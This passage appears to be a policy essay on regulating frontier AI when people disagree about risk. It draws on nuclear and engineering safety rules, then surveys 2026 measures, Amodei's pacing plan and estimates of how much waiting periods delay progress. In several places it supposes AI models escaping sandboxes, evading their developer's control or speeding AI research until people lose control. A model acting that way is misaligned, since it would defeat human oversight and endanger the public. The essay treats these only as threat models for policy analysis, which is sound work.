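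### Rules that leave probability out

Engineers call a rule deterministic if it states what a design must include or withstand, whatever the probability of the event it guards against. American reactors must meet one such rule, the single-failure criterion, which requires the safety systems to do their job even if any one component fails. An owner cannot avoid it by showing that the component rarely fails.

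The rule can exclude a design that is estimated to be safer. The example plant's two backup generators fail together about 1.4 times in every 1,000 demands, counting common-cause failures. Suppose the owner offers to replace them with a single generator that his engineers estimate would fail once in 10,000 demands. On that estimate the single generator is almost 14 times safer, but it would break the rule. The rule makes sense if regulators distrust such estimates. If the single generator's true failure rate were 1 in 500, the pair would be safer.

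Regulators also require layers of protection. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the coolant, and a containment building surrounds them all. The containment building held during the accident at Three Mile Island.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all use deterministic guarantees against unacceptable outcomes and probabilities for the remaining risks. They want the same approach for AI but think its opacity is an obstacle, so they call for research into AI components that engineers can prove safe.

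Even the single-failure criterion depends on a list of a reactor's components and an analysis of what happens when each one stops working. Nobody can draw up such a list for a neural network. The criterion is also weak against a single cause that disables several components at once, such as the tsunami that flooded the generators at Fukushima.

### Hansson's safe-design principles

Hansson describes four principles that engineers follow in many fields:

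- Inherently safe design removes the hazard, as when a builder uses fireproof materials instead of keeping inflammable ones cool.
- Safety factors provide spare strength.
- Negative feedback shuts a system down when something goes wrong. A dead man's handle, for example, stops a train if the driver falls asleep.
- Multiple independent barriers stand one behind another, so that each still works if the one before it fails.

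Under Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, engineers would seal the waste in copper canisters, pack clay around the canisters and bury them in deep rock. The usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment do not require all three barriers. Hansson considers the plan sensible anyway, because the copper may fail for a reason that the calculations left out.

Hansson makes the same argument about lifeboats. The Titanic had watertight compartments that supposedly made it unsinkable, and lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Suppose a shipbuilder now designs a ship with such a low calculated chance of sinking that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would still fit them, because the calculation might be wrong.

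Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say the analysis puts the chance of sinking at 1 in 10 million per voyage, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains an error and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The possible error adds

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million

which is ten times the calculated risk. Hansson doubts that anyone can accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is itself wrong, so the example gives the direction of the correction and not its size.

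The possibility that a risk estimate is wrong gives sceptics a reason to accept a precaution without changing their minds about the danger. A developer that is confident its models will not try to escape can still add a second sandbox in case it is wrong. But this argument has no obvious stopping point, because almost any precaution might prove useful if the estimate is wrong. Lifeboats are a good choice because they help whatever sinks the ship and cost little compared with the ship. A second sandbox is similar, but a year's delay is much harder to justify this way because the losses from waiting are so large.

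### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people accept the same rule but not the same justification for it. In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, he argues that legal systems depend on such agreements, because people with deep differences could otherwise settle very little. Two people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one because the species may be valuable to medicine and the other because she thinks humans have no right to destroy it.

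In the 1980s, members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on whether punishment should match an offender's guilt or prevent future crime, so they started from the average of past sentences. Nowak similarly based his reliability target for bridges on how older bridges had performed. Frontier AI developers have no comparable accepted practice to copy.

LeCun blamed the Hugging Face attack on badly designed sandboxes, so he has as much reason as Amodei to support a rule requiring better ones.

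Companies may also copy a precaution to attract staff, whatever they think of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, almost without fail. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and a rival that adopts a practice to impress recruits may adopt only the parts that recruits can see.

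In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not say when anyone should use them. People can agree to build such tools before they agree on when to use them. According to one comment published with the statement, a bad implementation could make things worse.

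The broadest agreement of this kind came on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, OpenAI and Meta both signed, although OpenAI's chief executive wants a slower pace and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg said the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

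The companies could agree easily because the accord left so much to them. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Sunstein's idea works best when people are vague about their reasons and precise about what to do. In the debate on slowing AI, the reverse has often been true. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "pacing" has become popular in Washington and San Francisco although no one knows what it means or how to carry it out. He warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody designs a good one first.

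### The rules in late 2026

Some of the measures below are law, and others are promises or proposals. They also differ in how much of a failure model they need.

| Measure | What it requires | Who judges | What it takes as settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks | The European Commission's AI Office | A list of dangers and a computing threshold |
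| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The state's attorney general | A list of catastrophic risks |
| US testing framework | Give the government early access to new models | Federal officials | Not public |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | The companies and their auditors | Very little |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | The evaluators | Very little at the start |
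| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | Courts | What reasonable care would have been |
| Compulsory insurance | Pay a premium before any harm happens | Insurers | The probability and cost of harm |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has dangerous capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*. Officials can apply this test without any opinion on misalignment. Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, even if they think this risk is imaginary. But each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk and its own safety margin, so a sceptical one may comply without doing much more than it had planned. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but still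 has to comply with the Act.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law thus specifies a failure mode and a scale of harm but lets companies choose their own precautions. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own safety framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

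The federal testing framework came from an executive order in June 2026, which called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration has refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what its testers count as dangerous. A company can obey a decision made this way without agreeing with it, but its rivals cannot learn from the decision what to fix in their own models.

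ABC News describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside a company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. The evaluators can start without an agreed failure model, because they can check whether the company's monitors are running and whether staff follow its procedures. They can publish what they find but, like the harbour committee in Baltimore, have no power to order action.

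### Liability and insurance

American courts judge negligence by whether a company took reasonable care, whatever it believed about the risk. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards therefore already carry some legal force, because a court can use them as evidence of what was reasonable. Following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932 a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost.

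The threat of a lawsuit still influences a builder only through the builder's own risk estimate. In the spending model, liability raises L, the builder's loss from a failure, but doesn't change p, the builder's estimate of the probability of failure. If L rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the sceptical builder goes from spending nothing to spending ln(10), or about 2.3. A court also cannot collect more than a company has. If a disaster costs $1 trillion and the company is worth $100 billion, at least nine-tenths of the harm goes uncompensated.

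Compulsory insurance replaces the company's risk estimate with the insurer's. Suppose an insurer puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss at 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000 if the company installs better monitoring. Before the insurer's profit and expenses, the monitoring cuts the yearly premium from $100 million to $10 million. Even a company that thinks the danger is imaginary would then save money by installing the monitoring, as long as it costs less than $90 million a year.

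American nuclear operators must buy the maximum private insurance available, under rules that go back to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. They must also contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, which gives each operator a financial interest in how carefully the others run their reactors. The insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants. The Act caps the industry's total liability, but Kierans and colleagues note that this does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

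Nuclear insurers could rely on fairly stable reactor designs and known physical limits. An insurer of frontier AI would have no record of catastrophic claims, and next year's model may behave differently from this year's. Insurance therefore needs a more complete failure model than any other measure in the table, but only the insurer has to believe it.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

In his first essay on pacing, in autumn 2026, Amodei asked every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators. He also wanted democratic governments to work with industry to manage the pace of AI, and he wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its technology export controls.

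His second essay, from 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would assess a frontier model each time they began training or using it internally, and the government could block models that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". A model much more capable than its predecessors could not help improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days.

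Amodei does not want to stop AI development. He thinks a halt would be infeasible, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states get ahead. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

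*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

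Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled these measures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes separate estimates using the group's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

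| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automatic | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
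| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year before AI progress becomes explosive | Larsen and Dean |

Six weeks shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Waiting periods also lose some of their effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is a little too low. All the waiting-period figures come from the same group's model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

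Counting the days of delay also leaves out what Anthropic does with them. If six weeks' work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a company also shows rivals it is serious by making a real sacrifice now.

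Others think the measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. He compares the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

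### Altman and Zuckerberg

ABC News reports that Altman supports a slower pace and says that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI wants federal rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, with shared measures of how close AI systems are to improving themselves. A company could follow most of these rules without accepting OpenAI's view of the danger.

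Zuckerberg says each company should ensure its own technology is safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). His main reason is that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He therefore considers market incentives and legal liability the best safeguards. He expects competition to push companies towards safer models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He also said companies could pause development over safety concerns (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

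Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers notice, but not for harm to outsiders or for a model that a company uses only internally. He does rely on liability, though, so he accepts one kind of rule that applies to companies whatever they believe about the risk, provided that it takes effect after the harm.

### Whether a threshold brings the dispute back

Any rule that can stop a company needs a threshold. In Amodei's plan the threshold is unacceptable risk, and an official has to decide whether a model has reached it. An official who puts the danger at 1 in 10 will block models that another, who puts it at 1 in a million, will approve, so the plan moves the dispute from the companies to the regulator without settling it.

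Lifland accepts that contested judgments are probably unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Westover has less faith in judging models one at a time. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgments under pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Regulators might also favor some companies over others.

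He prefers rules that an inspector can check without estimating any model's risk. One of his proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until it was six months old. Another would limit the computing power they use for such research. An inspector could check the first from dates and the second from records of computer use. Larsen and Dean would have independent auditors verify how each company uses its computers.

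Rules like these resemble a bridge code, which settles the argument once instead of for each bridge. Legislators still have to choose between a two-month wait and a six-month one, and their choice will depend on how dangerous they think AI is. But they can compromise more easily on the length of a wait than on whether misalignment is real. If some want no wait and others want a year, they can agree on 90 days without either side having to admit it was wrong.

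People who disagree about the risk still need to agree on a failure mode. A waiting period guards against AI systems that speed up AI research until people lose control, but does much less about a flaw that appears only when customers use a model. The rule must also define what counts as a new model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none qualifies. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every improvement, which he considers generous.

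### Whether such a rule is worth its cost

A numerical limit that everyone accepts may still protect nobody, just as stronger steel in the deck would not have saved the Tacoma Narrows bridge. A rule adopted without a failure model could delay medical advances or help less careful rivals catch up, while leaving the danger much as it was. The estimates for the 60-day wait support this worry. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two".

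Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also doubts that a society that stopped AI development would have much trouble restarting it. Her argument is persuasive to people who share her risk estimate, but a rule is also supposed to bind people who don't share it.

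Jones's figures can be used to calculate how low an estimate of the risk can be before the reply fails. He valued avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person. At that rate, a delay that cost each person $500 (an invented figure) would be worthwhile if it removed a risk of death of at least 1 in 20,000. The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 debates gave a median estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the delay would have to remove only about 4% of that risk to be worthwhile. Someone who put the risk at 1 in a million would pay at most $10 to remove all of it, and so would reject the delay however well it worked.

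A costly rule can therefore make sense to many sceptics, but only if it reduces the risk. Nobody can say whether a 90-day wait removes 4% of the risk or none of it, because there is no agreed failure model from which to calculate the reduction. Lifland's group thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower AI progress and probably an agreement with China.

Legislators can limit any waste by starting with cheap measures that produce evidence and by giving expensive rules an expiry date. Incident reports and evaluators' findings could supply some of the kind of data that reactor engineers got from records of failed pumps and near misses. A sceptic who expects nothing alarming in those reports has as much reason to ask for them as someone who expects the opposite.
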